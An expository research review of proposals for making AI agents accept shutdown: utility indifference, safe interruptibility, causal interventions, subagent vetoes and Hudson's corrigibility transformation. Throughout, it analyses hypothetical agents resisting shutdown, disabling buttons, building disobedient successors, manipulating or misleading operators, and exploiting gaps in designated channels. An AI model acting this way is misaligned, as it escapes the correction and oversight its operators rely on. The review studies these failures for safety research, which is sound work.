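Holtman's remedy is to make tampering require more resources. In one design, an operations centre regularly sends the agent a message, signed with a secret key, permitting it to continue its task. The agent treats the absence of a message as a button press, so it also stops if the cable is cut. To keep running against the operators' wishes, it would have to crack the encryption or steal the key, which would use resources it could use to make cars. Holtman also suggests penalising any object that enters a safety zone around the hardware, though he accepts that the agent may find loopholes in the definition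 of the zone.

### Successors and helpers

Holtman's correction, unlike the 2015 one, does not compensate the agent for losses caused by rewriting its own reward function. Suppose the agent changes its shutdown reward function and would then earn only 100 instead of 190 after the press, as measured by the original function. The correction is still 190, because it subtracts what an agent with the original function would have earned. The total falls from 380 to 290, so the agent has a reason to preserve its shutdown behaviour in itself and its successors, provided there is some chance of a press.

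A separate sub-agent is harder to deal with. In another simulation, the agent could add a second petrol line run by a sub-agent. It could choose a sub-agent that obeyed a stop signal or, for the same price, one that ignored it. With the correction alone, the agent was indifferent between them. Holtman then changed the task reward to include a penalty of 10,000 for any state in which an agent following the shutdown reward function could not earn a minimum amount. The correction does not cancel this penalty, because the penalty is part of the task reward, so the agent now chose the sub-agent that obeyed the signal.

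The penalty serves as a detector for unstoppable helpers, but it misses some of them. The shutdown reward function counts finished cars, so a helper that goes on making petrol engines forever does not trigger it. A wider penalty would need definitions of "stopped" and of "a sub-agent that this agent created". Holtman shows that these are hard to define with the example of a hobby club, subsidised by the agent, whose members enjoy building engines for the agent's cars. After a press the agent will probably end the subsidy, but it is unclear whether it should also disband the club or stop the members from starting another with their own money. For helpers like these, Holtman relies on an incentive he expects capable agents to have anyway, because an agent unsure of its future sub-goals benefits from helpers it can redirect.

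### Six requirements in a non-hostile universe

Holtman adds a sixth requirement to the five from 2015. The agent must maintain the sensors and actuators it will need for a minimally successful shutdown. His paper supports the six requirements in different ways.

| Requirement | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Shut down after a press | Proof that the agent then acts exactly like one with only the shutdown reward function |
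| 2. Do not prevent a press | Design measures that make tampering costly, and a task that gives no reason to touch the button |
| 3. Do not cause a press | The same measures and the same condition on the task |
| 4. Create only obedient helpers and successors | Proof that the agent has a reason to preserve its shutdown reward function; a penalty and an expected incentive for helpers |
| 5. Otherwise pursue the task | Proof that before a press the agent acts exactly like one with only the task reward function, including the penalty |
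| 6. Keep what shutdown needs in working order | The penalty, which works in simulation if nothing in the universe defeats it |

The proofs hold in what Holtman calls non-hostile universes. The main condition is that the agent can always choose a best action that leaves its reward function unchanged. His Unstoppable Weasel violates this condition by chewing through the agent's wiring whatever the agent does, so no agent is corrigible in its universe. In another example, a Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its own correction. The agent refused a bribe of 4 but accepted 6, and then began lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, it took a bribe of about 5,000 to persuade the agent. If the penalty is too large, the agent might spend heavily on protection from meteorites or give in to implausible threats.

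Holtman found that he could not complete the proof without also assuming that nothing outside the agent's computer can react to which reward function is inside it. He concluded that if this condition failed, an agent would build a device to detect the shutdown reward function and sabotage electric car production upon detecting it. The sabotage would lower V_S(x), which the correction subtracts, so the agent would receive a larger correction. The agent would also lobby for an earlier button press to receive the correction sooner. A revised correction removes the need for the condition by calculating both values as though the agent's original reward function were still in its computer.

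### Interruptions that are not part of the task

Holtman's agent predicts the button press as an event in its world. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) takes a different approach, for agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. Its example is a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. Half the time it rains, and a human has to shut the robot down and carry it in. If the robot learns from these interruptions as though they were part of its task, it has more reason to stay indoors.

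To prevent this, Orseau and Armstrong leave the robot's observations and rewards unchanged and temporarily override its choice of action. A function I maps the history so far to the probability of an interruption. During an interruption, a policy the designers wrote chooses the actions. They want the robot to learn to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again.

Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates how good an action is by assuming that the best available action will follow, so a forced action doesn't lower the estimate. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action that actually follows, so it learns to avoid places where interruptions happen. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by substituting the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

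The guarantee requires some presses to fail at first, because an agent that people always interrupt in the same place may never explore enough to learn its task. In the proof for the most general agent, the chance that an interruption succeeds at step t is at most 1 − 1/log(t + 1), or about 93% after a million steps. An operator who held the button down would still soon interrupt the agent.

The guarantee also depends on keeping the interruption out of the task, whereas *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes it. The agent has to cross a square that has a 50% chance of freezing it until the end of the episode, and it keeps losing points while frozen. It earns the highest expected reward by taking a detour to a button that disables the interruption.

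Orseau and Armstrong don't explain how to recognise a genuine command. They stress that the function I, which determines what happens after somebody presses the red button or sends a signed message, is part of the agent and not of the environment. The designers have to supply it. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the function reads an observation that is either PUSHED or RELEASED and interrupts the agent if it is PUSHED. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) uses the same function for drones and adds another for handing control back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop and that the agent cannot tamper with.

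### The rock on the button

Turner objected after reading Holtman's abstract and about six pages of the paper. He thought the paper dealt with a narrow case, in which the designers already know the agent's environment and concepts well enough to pick out the event "the shutdown button is pressed" in its world model. In his view, nobody knows how to pick out such things robustly. He accepted that a simplified model can be useful without solving this problem, but wanted the paper to flag the assumption and its limits.

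Turner also complained that Holtman used "corrigible" to mean that an agent had a formal property that might match corrigible behaviour in some situations. To Turner, a corrigible agent's thinking gives it no reason to control people or avoid deactivation, and it defers to people because its own motives may be flawed. He thought indifference to a button was necessary for this but not sufficient.

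Holtman replied that his paper defines its properties and proves them under conditions, as mathematical papers usually do. He called Turner's claim about world models "deeply misleading". Engineers routinely identify simple binary signals such as stop buttons in existing AI systems, including those with learned models. Even when engineers cannot inspect the model, they can test the system in a range of conditions and then keep it within that range. This would not help with a system that rebuilds its entire reasoning and may end up with different concepts. Holtman advised against building one without massive breakthroughs.

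Turner agreed that engineers can do this for existing agents. But he asked how an agent whose off-switch is a channel carrying a 0 or a 1 at each step would tell the worlds in which humans are pressing the button from the worlds in which a rock fell on it. He thought even this example was unrealistically simple, because an advanced system built with current methods would probably have a much messier model. He also rejected the appeal to tested conditions. People might not survive the tests of a very capable system, and he did not see how anyone could keep its environment the same afterwards, asking whether that meant "pausing the world forever".

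Holtman answered that any button press should stop his agent, whether a human or a rock caused it. He didn't trust a learned classifier to tell the two apart in every future emergency, and preferred to accept that a stray rock might stop the agent and cause some inconvenience. As for the environment, he gave the example of an AI in a paperclip factory. Its operators could keep the AI in and keep disruptive people and radically new technology out, using physical barriers, automatic interlocks and supervisors willing to use a kill switch. Holtman, who has worked in safety engineering, was trying to reduce the risk and did not claim that these measures would eliminate it.

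### The signal and the event

Holtman's paper does state the assumption, but further in than Turner seems to have read. When he introduces his reward functions, Holtman writes that he simply assumes the sensors work as described, and he treats hacking of the agent's perception as out of scope. The proof depends on this assumption, but neither the abstract nor the proof's numbered conditions include it.

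The proof is about a signal, so a rock pressing the button does not refute it. The agent switches to its shutdown behaviour whatever sets off the signal, and it expects to gain nothing by making the switch happen sooner or later. It therefore has no reason to cause false presses, which should be about as rare as ordinary accidents. Holtman's choice to have the agent stop for all of them is sensible wherever stopping is safe.

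Turner's objection is stronger when people want the agent to stop and no signal arrives. Treating silence as a press handles broken equipment, but not a stolen key or operators who keep sending genuine permission because the agent has misled them. Holtman's correction, like the 2015 one, leaves the agent free to mislead operators for the sake of its task. He acknowledges in his second version that an agent can meet all six requirements and still do some "lobbying for other reasons". In an online discussion, he said the button exists so that people can correct bad influence once they have identified it.

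Holtman and Turner also have different tasks in mind for the agent's world model. Holtman's agent needs to predict what its button sensor will read, an ordinary prediction problem that Turner concedes existing systems can handle. To predict whether a person has freely decided to stop the agent, the model would need to represent people and their reasons, and the designers would need to find that representation. Turner is right that Holtman offers no method for this, but he doesn't show that a stop button is useless without one.

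Holtman's defence narrows the scope of his result. His paper offers a safety layer for "arbitrarily advanced" agents, but in his replies he recommends keeping agents in tested conditions and not building agents that overhaul their own reasoning. This advice may be workable in a locked factory, but it is harder to follow for an agent with an internet connection, which Holtman himself says can create new ways of acting on the world.

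## Proposals that reason as if the button could not be influenced

Holtman's agent can predict that its actions will hasten or delay a button press, but a correction to its utility removes the incentive to do either. Other proposals have the agent compare its options as if the button's state were fixed from outside the world, so no option can look better because it changes that state. If this works, the agent gains nothing by trying to influence the button, so nobody has to detect such attempts.

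### Conditioning and intervening

A drop in a barometer's needle is a reason to expect rain, unless someone pushed the needle down. Predicting rain from an observed drop is conditioning. Pushing the needle down is an intervention, which sets a variable in a causal model directly, so that its normal causes no longer affect it. Researchers write this intervention as do(needle low).

The 2015 correction conditions on the button not being pressed, so the agent in the coin-toss example builds an arm to press it.

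A warehouse agent is waiting for a shipment that has a 60% chance of arriving on time. Its task utility is 10 if the shipment is on time and 0 if it is late. If the agent does not interfere, the operators have a 20% chance of pressing the shutdown button, whether or not the shipment is on time. The agent can also rig the fire alarm to go off if the shipment is late. Rigging the alarm reduces the agent's utility by 1, and the operators are certain to press the button if the alarm goes off.

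| Action | Expected task utility given no press | Expected task utility under do(no press) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the alarm alone | 6 | 6 |
| Rig the alarm | 9 | 5 |

If the agent rigs the alarm, an unpressed button means that the shipment came, so conditioning on the unpressed button gives a payoff of 10 − 1 = 9. Under the intervention, the unpressed button is no evidence about the shipment, which still has a 40% chance of being late. Rigging the alarm then only lowers the agent's payoff by 1, so the agent doesn't do it. Its designers did not have to define "frightening the operators" to get this result.

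### Causal indifference

An agent that considered only an unpressed button would have no reason to prepare for a press. Causal indifference therefore adds the other case. As Carey and Everitt formulate it, the agent chooses the plan that maximises

E[task utility | do(no press)] + E[shutdown utility | do(press)].

The agent can't raise this total by making a press more or less likely, but it can raise it by staying ready to stop. Disobedient construction software would cause a loss of a million in a shutdown. The 2015 correction cancelled that loss, but causal indifference subtracts nothing, so the loss counts. The obedient software scores 9.99 + 7 = 16.99, and the disobedient software scores 10 − 1,000,000.

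*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) gets the same behaviour from an ordinary utility function and a hidden three-sided die. With a tiny probability, an invisible mechanism stops the button from going down, and with the same probability, a second mechanism pushes it down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent can see the button but not the die, and it receives task utility only if the first mechanism jams the button and shutdown utility only if the second pushes it.

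The agent may know that the button is almost certainly working normally, but it has nothing to gain or lose in that case. In the two cases that affect its utility, applying force to the button makes no difference. Taylor expects such an agent to gather resources, put off important decisions until it has seen the button, and then pursue whichever utility applies.

She also gives two reasons why she thinks the approach fails. One is that the agent will accept bad bets, because it acts as though the state of the button did not depend on whether anyone tried to press it. Suppose an operator has a 50% chance of pushing the button. A bookmaker offers to pay the agent 2 if somebody pushes the button and it stays up, and to collect 1 otherwise. The bet is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in task utility under do(no press), so the agent accepts if the shutdown utility ignores money. But a working button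 never stays up when pushed, so the agent loses 1 every time.

The other problem, which Taylor credits to Yudkowsky, is more dangerous. If operators push the button and it doesn't move, they will try something else to stop the agent, such as bombs. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they push it, and bombs would cut the agent's task utility from 10 to 0. The agent then expects to lose 2 if the button is jammed, and would give up almost that much to prevent the operators from resisting, perhaps by psychologically manipulating them. It would do this even though a jam is very unlikely. Taylor considers telling people not to resist a brittle and unrealistic fix. The intervention removes the agent's reason to influence the button, but can leave it with a reason to influence what people do when the button fails.

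### Two subagents with a veto

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) divides the two calculations between subagents inside one AI. The task subagent pursues the task utility and assumes that the button won't be pressed, while the shutdown subagent pursues the shutdown utility and assumes that it will be. If either subagent vetoes an action, the AI takes a default action instead.

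The subagents can make an agreement before the button's state is determined. The task subagent promises to hand over control if somebody presses the button, which loses it nothing by its own estimate, and the shutdown subagent promises to hand over control if nobody does. The subagent whose assumption about the button turns out to be right then controls the AI. Until then, the veto keeps shutdown possible. The shutdown subagent would presumably block the AI from creating a helper that cared only about the task, because the helper would score worse on the shutdown utility than the default action.

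Neither subagent sees any way to influence the button, so Wentworth and Lorell expect the AI to leave it alone. They are least confident of this claim, because bets with outside agents that don't share the subagents' assumptions might give the AI a stake in whether the button is pressed.

One commenter offered a counterexample with three equally likely cases. The button is pressed in the first and unpressed in the second, and both subagents get a utility of 0 in each. In the third, the AI wins a lottery and gains control of the button, an outcome worth 6 to the task subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent. If the AI plans to leave the button unpressed after winning, instead of pressing it, the task subagent's average over the unpressed cases rises from 0 to 3 and the shutdown subagent's average over the pressed cases rises from −3 to 0, so both favour the plan. The reply was that these averages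 come from conditioning on the button's state, and the commenter agreed. Under an intervention, each subagent averages over all three cases, so the task subagent gets 2 and the shutdown subagent gets −2 whatever the AI plans to do with the button.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their design leaves several problems unsolved. The AI has no reason to keep the button working, and if it kills the operators as a side effect, it "doesn't particularly care". A subagent might break out and act alone instead of bargaining. Designers still have to write both utility functions, divide bargaining power between the subagents, and choose a default action. If the default is to do nothing, which is the obvious choice, a shutdown subagent that cannot improve on it will veto everything else.

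One commenter suspected that the shutdown subagent would veto every long-term investment, since it is certain that the AI will stop before the investment pays off. The authors answered that this depends on how the shutdown utility counts the investment's cost. Another commenter raised Taylor's problem of bad bets. The suggested fix was a third subagent that bets inside the AI using an unaltered model of the world, but the authors didn't know whether this would bring back the incentive to influence the button.

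The commenter also objected that the AI has no reason to let people near the button. Both subagents have bet everything on the button's state, so they want to see it clearly, and people might hide it or cut its wires. The commenter expected the button to end up in a "high security vault, surrounded by sensors and no humans".

### Intervening on the wish to press

The forum post *Stop button* applies the intervention to whether people want to press the button, rather than to the button itself. Its utility function has one part for stopping and one for the task. The stopping part measures whether somebody presses the button and the AI shuts down, under an intervention that makes people want to press it. The task part is the task utility under an intervention that makes people not want to press it.

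An AI with this utility function has a reason to keep the button out of the vault. If it locked the button away, people who wanted to press it couldn't, and the value of the stopping part of the utility function would fall. The AI would even have a reason to press the button for people who couldn't reach it.

The post lists several flaws. The AI would watch people obsessively for signs that they wanted to press the button. It would have a reason to keep them alive, possibly in conditions worse than death. It would have no reason to connect the plans it had already set in motion to the button. In one of the post's scenarios, the AI stops on command while its drones go on to kill everyone, and both parts of the utility are still high.

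The proposal requires a model of the world in which designers can find a variable for "human wants to press the button". The author suggests training one model of physics and another of people, linked only through people's bodies, so that designers could swap in a person with a different wish. That person would have to go about pressing the button as real people do, or the AI might learn to allow only some strange way of pressing it. One commenter said the proposal is progress only if the wish to press the button is easier to specify than other things people want.

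Even a variable that correctly tracked whether people want to press the button would miss some tampering. In another scenario, aliens alter people's brains so that they want to press the button, and the AI presses it for them. The post again rates both parts of the utility as high, since the people do want to press it. To exclude this case, designers would need a variable for whether people came to want this freely, and finding one is the same problem as building a manipulation detector.

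### Inferring the branch from people's reactions

The AI in *Stop button* doesn't know at first which of the two interventions applies, and people's behaviour is its only evidence. A critic in the comments argued that it would so have a reason to run a test, such as frightening people to see whether they reached for the button. If they didn't, the AI would infer that something was holding their wishes fixed, and it could get on with its task. If they did, it would have evidence that it was supposed to stop. The AI would therefore have a reason to manipulate people even though it expected no change in what they wanted.

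The author replied that an intervention would be in force throughout training, so the AI would never see people's wishes respond to its behaviour and would have no reason to think that frightening them revealed anything. It would learn more by keeping the button within easy reach, because people who want to press it will then do so.

The critic then considered the case where people's wishes change at unknown times. An AI that expected such a change might resist shutdown and keep people around for testing until it happened. After several rounds, the critic proposed a version in which an endless random sequence, outside the AI's control, determines people's wishes at every moment. The critic couldn't find a flaw in this version in half a minute and called that progress. But the post's author rejected it, because over an endless sequence people would almost certainly want to press the button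 at some point, and the AI would press it at once.

The author and the critic did not settle what would happen after training. The critic expected a capable AI to notice that real people do react to what it does. It would then be in a situation unlike any it had trained in, so its good behaviour in training would be weak evidence of what it would do next. The author thought a neural network might learn an exception for this one kind of human behaviour, but conceded that the objection needed more thought. The author also gave an example of a bad bet, in which somebody offers the AI $100,000 if it does something very unsafe and nobody shuts it down. The AI takes the bet because it ignores its own effect on people's wishes.

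The critic's doubt applies mainly to designs that train an AI to believe something false. Wentworth and Lorell's intervention happens when the AI plans, so the AI could in principle know that people react to it and still ignore this when planning. They list making such a design work in practice as one of their unsolved problems.

### Choosing the variable

A shutdown order passes along a causal chain. People have reasons to stop the AI, they decide to stop it, someone presses the button, and a wire carries the signal to the AI. The designers have to choose where in this chain to intervene. The AI then has no incentive to tamper with that point, either directly or by changing something before it. It also has no incentive to protect anything before that point, and everything after it still has to work.

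A commenter questioned the last part of the chain in Wentworth and Lorell's design. The subagents are certain about the button but not about the wire, so they might tamper with the wire. Wentworth and Lorell replied that both subagents want an accurate reading, since each is sure the reading will favour it. The commenter had also considered an intervention on the signal. Each subagent would then expect the right signal to arrive with or without a wire, so the AI might leave out the part that carries the signal when it copied itself. Wentworth and Lorell agreed that the AI would copy itself, but said the important thing was that the copies respect the signal. That seems right for an intervention on the button, but it doesn't show that copies would keep the wire under an intervention on the signal.

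As Holtman argued, a signal is relatively easy to find in an AI's model, but intervening on it gives the AI no reason to protect the people who send it. Intervening on their decision to send it would protect more of the chain, but designers would first have to find that decision in the model. Even the button raises this difficulty. Wentworth and Lorell ask, without attempting an answer, how to make sure that the two subagents and the operators all mean the same thing by a pressed button, and that this meaning survives as the subagents learn more.

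Another commenter objected that the button is only a sensor for whether people have decided to stop the AI, and that the AI should care about the decision itself. A diamond-mining robot that cares about diamonds has no reason to feed its camera fake pictures of them, and an AI that cares about people's decisions would likewise have no reason to press its own button. The reply was that the usual version of this idea has a known fault: once an AI has learned what people want as well as it can, their orders give it little new information, and it may stop deferring to them.

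The commenter was not troubled by this, and thought a very advanced AI should ask for good evidence before stopping, so that a drunk or a small child couldn't switch it off. The commenter also thought the idea would work for an AI that obeyed simply because people want to be obeyed. But the idea needs a definition of a free, genuine and informed choice. The commenter called this very complex to model and proposed that a mathematical treatment explicitly assume it as already solved, which would at least make clear that the proof depends on a detector.

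A comment on a related post, *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, shows why the definition is difficult. An AI whose job is to make money for its owner persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs a money-making AI. This does its job but also gives its owner a reason not to switch it off. Another commenter suggested looking inside the AI to see whether it had counted the lower chance of a button press as an advantage. An AI that reasons under an intervention would not count it, but the stipend would still give the owner a reason to leave the AI running.

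### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt judge an agent by the outcome, whatever its motives. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets the three conditions of their proof: it obeys the human, keeps her vigilant, and is cautious, meaning that she can stop it without ending up worse off than under the neutral baseline. An agent is obedient if it and any subagents shut down with probability 1 under do(request to stop).

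Their example is a chatbot that tries to keep a user talking. It violates obedience if it opens a new window after she asks it to stop, vigilance if it steers the conversation so that she doesn't ask when she should, and caution if it makes itself so indispensable that stopping it would seriously harm her.

Obedience is defined using an intervention, so it covers requests the human would never normally make. The 2015 form of indifference achieves only a weaker version of obedience, which covers requests that can occur. Causal indifference can achieve the full version as long as an obedient plan exists. But the proof relies on the same bridging assumption as the proof for the 2015 form, and causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to keep the human vigilant.

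For example, suppose writing an honest progress report lowers task utility from 10 to 9.9 and has no effect on shutdown utility. The report might lead the human to stop a faulty agent, but both terms of the formula fix in advance whether she requests shutdown, so the report's influence on her decision changes neither term. The agent therefore doesn't write the report, since doing so would only lower task utility. It will inform her only if this helps with the task or with an orderly shutdown.

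Under this definition, the human must do much of the detection. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth 4 or −6 to her, and stopping is worth 0. If the agent reports honestly, she continues after good news and stops after bad news, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. If the agent always reports good news, its report carries no information and continuing is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so a vigilant human must stop it. Carey and Everitt calculate the expected utilities from the agent's actual policy, so she must decide correctly for the agent she has, even though both agents may send her the same message.

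The definition of vigilance allows any number of false alarms but no misses, so the human can always meet it by stopping every agent. Carey and Everitt show that if she has any chance of a lapse, her expected loss could be arbitrarily large under some utility function she might have had, even with the same lapses. They suggest supporting her with methods such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, agents trained to explain the consequences of their plans, and tools that look for lies inside a model. They expect some of these methods to fall short of certainty. Each method would also be a detector that could make mistakes.

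### A module outside the agent's reasoning

All these proposals rely on the agent's own model to represent a button, a wish or a request. Carey's earlier paper, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when the designers have made a mistake in the agent. In its games, an agent that tries to learn what a human wants has a 10% chance of starting with a sign error in its reward function. If it has the error, there is a 50% chance that it does something that causes the human a loss of 50. The expected loss from the error is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 × 50 = 2.5. The human can gain at most 2, so she expects a net loss no matter what orders she gives.

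Adding a shutdown command that the agent is free to ignore doesn't help, because the faulty agent has no reason to obey. Hard-coding obedience raises the best expected result to 0.9. But if the agent can reach its goal while avoiding the states in which the human can shut it down, the faulty agent does so, and the human again expects to lose. A simple form of utility indifference prevents this only when the detour leaves the agent worse off. The agent still takes the detour if it brings even a trivial gain, such as being able to use the button's parts for something else.

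Carey therefore sets conditions for the small verified shutdown module he recommends. The agent must have a small incentive to keep the module and no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it. Both requirements must hold even if the agent's reward function, initial beliefs or set of available actions is wrong.

The module can read a signal that the designers chose, so it does not depend on the agent's idea of a button. It is harder to give the agent the right incentives. Causal indifference would discourage the detour, because the agent would gain only a little if nobody ordered a stop and would lose its shutdown utility if somebody did. But the agent would have to represent the order and the shutdown correctly, and the designers' mistake may be in that representation. Carey thought it feasible to describe a system that met his conditions, but his paper does not construct one.

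## Hudson's corrigibility transformation: listed channels and listed successors

An agent that reasons under an intervention treats the button's state as fixed, even if it knows that it isn't. *Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto, gets a similar effect by giving the agent a real power to refuse. The paper was first released in October 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Its agent can refuse, without penalty, any order to stop or to change its goal, but it gets slightly more reward for accepting. Hudson treats shutdown as one kind of goal update, because giving an agent a new goal is much like shutting it down and replacing it.

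The method modifies almost any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates, and Hudson proves that the new agent performs as well as the old one until an update arrives. Designers have to specify which channels carry proper updates, but they don't have to list the ways an agent might block the button. Extending the method to successors also requires a list of the actions that create disobedient ones.

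### A power to refuse that the agent doesn't use

Hudson adapts the grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds* so that the direct path to a target crosses a tile that may send a shutdown request, and a button off the path disables these requests. Suppose the tile sends a request 90% of the time, shutting down is worth 0, and reaching the target is worth 20 by the direct path but 16 by the button, which takes longer.

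An agent that can refuse requests takes the direct path and refuses. If the designers remove its ability to refuse, the direct path is worth only 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the agent goes to the button first. If they reward it for shutting down, it may step back onto the tile until a request comes.

The transformation changes the agent's goal in four steps:

1. Every action comes in two versions. In one, written a₀, the agent refuses any update that arrives during the action, and in the other, a₁, it accepts. Refusing is free, so the detour to the button now wastes 4 and prevents nothing that a refusal wouldn't.
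2. The agent cares only about its reward for the current action. That reward is the total it would expect under the original goal from taking the action. It no longer matters to the agent whether it has the same goal at the next step, but the predicted total is still higher for actions that protect the goal.
3. The prediction therefore always assumes that the agent refuses updates, even when it accepts them.
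4. The agent gets a small bonus, δ, for choosing the version that accepts.

The reward for action a in state s is Q(s, a₀) if the agent refuses updates and Q(s, a₀) + δ if it accepts them. Q(s, a₀) is the expected total reward under the original goal if the agent takes the action, refuses updates and then continues to pursue that goal. In the table, the bonus δ is 8.

| Plan | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
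|---|---|---|
| Direct path, refuse | 20 | 20 |
| Direct path, accept | 2 | 28 |
| Button first, refuse | 16 | 16 |
| Button first, accept | 16 | 24 |

The agent now takes the direct path and shuts down if it receives a request. Any positive bonus gives this result because the bonus is available on both routes, whereas a fixed shutdown reward has to fall within a certain range. The agent earns the bonus whether or not a request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

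Unlike the agent in the 2015 coin-toss example, Hudson's agent has no reason to build an arm that presses its button when the agent loses. If it refused the arm's press, it would still have the same losing coin, so building the arm would gain it nothing.

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the best actions would always be the same even if the goal were guaranteed to survive every proper update. Theorem 3.1 in *Corrigibility Transformation* shows that the transformed goal is corrigible whenever the original goal is "basic", meaning that it places no value on which goal the agent has. The performance claim also requires a condition much like Holtman's, that the agent's actions have the same effects on the world whichever goal it holds. Hudson expects violations of this condition in practice to favour the transformed agent, since people are likely to cooperate more with a machine they can correct.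 Another result shows that the agent has no reason to resist an override partway through an action, which matters if the action is dangerous.

Nobody could write down Q for a complicated task, so Hudson proposes training a second output of the agent's neural network, called a critic, to predict it. The critic needs some examples of refusals to learn what happens after them, so Hudson suggests that the agent sometimes refuse updates during training even after choosing to accept them. Orseau and Armstrong's robots likewise need some interruptions to fail early in training.

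### Which signals count as proper

The first detector is a function, τ, that takes a state of the world and returns 1 if an update signal came through a designated channel during the last action, and 0 otherwise. Another function, τᵤ, returns 1 if the signal led to an update. Hudson's definition of corrigibility uses τᵤ, and the performance guarantee holds until τ first returns 1.

No step of the algorithm computes τ. But the algorithm lets the agent refuse updates from designated channels, so some part of the system has to identify those updates. Hudson leaves it to the designers to choose the channels and build that part.

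Relabelling the tile on the direct path is enough to reverse the agent's behaviour. If the tile isn't a designated channel, the agent can't refuse its signal, so the direct path is worth 2 even in the prediction. With the bonus, the agent earns 10 for the direct path and 24 for going to the button first, so it disables the tile.

Hudson wants this behaviour when the signal is improper. But an operator in an emergency might cut the power at a circuit breaker that nobody thought to designate. τ would classify this genuine attempt to stop the agent as improper, which is a false alarm. An agent that foresaw the power cut would have as much reason to disable the breaker as it had before the transformation.

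A miss occurs if a thief steals the operators' credentials and sends an order through the proper channel. The function returns 1 and the agent accepts the order, as the theorem requires. A false press of Holtman's button only stops his agent, but Hudson's channels can also carry new goals, so a forged message could leave the agent running and working for the thief.

The agent also has no incentive to protect the credentials. Suppose that better security would reduce its task reward by 1. The prediction assumes that the agent would refuse the thief's order anyway, so the security brings no benefit to offset the loss. In an impact statement, Hudson writes that people must choose carefully which channels to designate, who may use them and for which updates, and suggests voluntary commitments, regulation or oversight bodies. These could reduce the number of forged orders, but the agent would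 still obey any that got through.

Hudson also acknowledges in a footnote that the transformation discourages blocking updates only if blocking has some downside for the agent. If it has none, the agent is indifferent to whether it blocks them, so Hudson advises building the channels so that disrupting them always has at least a small downside for the agent.

That loss also has to exceed any side benefit of disabling shutdown requests. If the route past the button were slightly quicker and worth 20.1, the agent would take it and disable shutdown requests on the way. It would still count as corrigible, because it would choose the same route if no update could ever affect it. Small side benefits had the same effect on Holtman's simulated agent.

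The same applies to a false report that saves the agent some work and happens to reassure its operators. Hudson accepts that an AI may prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect, and points to research on agents that avoid large or unfamiliar effects. Hudson thinks designers can build Carey and Everitt's vigilance requirement into the original goal, but they would then need to define manipulation there.

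### The list of bad successors

An agent may have two reasons to build a successor that ignores the operators. An obedient successor may take more resources to build, and the operators may later divert it from its task. Hudson removes the second reason by letting the agent refuse updates to every agent it creates, and to every agent those create in turn, as well as to itself. Its reward is calculated as if it refuses them all, so the prospect of an update no longer makes an obedient successor less attractive.

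To deal with any remaining advantage, Hudson adds a penalty to a "known set" of actions, A_NRC, that create successors which would resist updates or create others that would. The penalty is larger than the difference between the highest and lowest values of any actions, so an action in the set can never beat one outside it. Theorem 3.6 states that the agent will never have an incentive to create a disobedient successor. The proof depends on the set containing every action that creates one.

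Suppose that, even with the power to refuse, a disobedient successor is worth 100 to the agent and an obedient one is worth 60. The agent can also get the disobedient successor by a roundabout method that isn't in the set, but the extra effort reduces its value to 95. If values run from 0 to 100, a penalty of 101 lowers the value of the listed action to −1, so the agent chooses the unlisted one. It would give up as much as 40 to find such a method, since the best permitted alternative is worth 60.

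The size of the gap matters. If most of the original difference came from the risk that operators would redirect an obedient successor, the power to refuse might raise the obedient successor's value to 97, and the method worth 95 would no longer be attractive. This part of the design is useful even if the list is incomplete. It presumably helps less when the agent is about to hand over to a replacement and won't be there to refuse.

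Hudson writes that a complete definition of the actions that create new agents is beyond the scope of the work. As a short-term approximation, *Corrigibility Transformation* suggests counting actions that train a neural network using an incorrigible goal. An agent could avoid this description by downloading a model somebody else had trained, paying a contractor to do the training, or writing an ordinary program with no neural network in it.

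Applying the description requires a way to tell whether a goal is incorrigible. Hudson defines corrigibility in terms of updates from designated channels, so a mistake about the channels can also put the wrong actions in the set. A successor that obeyed only a forged channel would count as corrigible if the designers had designated that channel by mistake. Making the set broader can rule out useful actions, because the penalty outweighs any possible benefit. If the set included all training of neural networks, the agent would never train a harmless image classifier, however useful it was.

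Hudson gives a good argument against such lists at the start of the paper. Designers could penalise both refusing shutdown and pressing the button in the grid, but Hudson argues that in a richer world nobody could specify every way of preventing a signal, and the AI might notice channels that people had missed. Hudson therefore prefers to discourage the whole class of such actions through a property they share. The transformation does this for the agent's own updates, but the penalty on successors again names actions one by one.

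The essay *Simplifying Corrigibility* offers a possible defence by arguing that corrigibility should mean only that an agent doesn't prevent its own shutdown. Of the requirements proposed in 2015, it argues, this is the only one that conflicts with what most goals favour. The other properties are largely desirable, but designers can pursue them separately. On this definition, an incomplete list of successors is a fault in some other safeguard. The distinction may help researchers divide up the work, but operators need both safeguards, since a successor could keep running after they stop the original agent. Hudson's paper also concedes that a corrigible agent is of little value if it replaces itself with a more capable agent that isn't corrigible.

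### Goal tampering and the timing of reward

Hudson also has a result about self-modification that needs no list. An agent trained with rewards may come to value the reward number itself rather than the results the number is supposed to measure. It then has a reason to alter its critic to raise the number, or to give itself an easier goal. Hudson calls this goal tampering. The test for it caps the value of every outcome in which the agent's goal has changed at the value of the same outcome with the goal intact. If the cap changes which action is best, the agent stood to gain from changing its goal.

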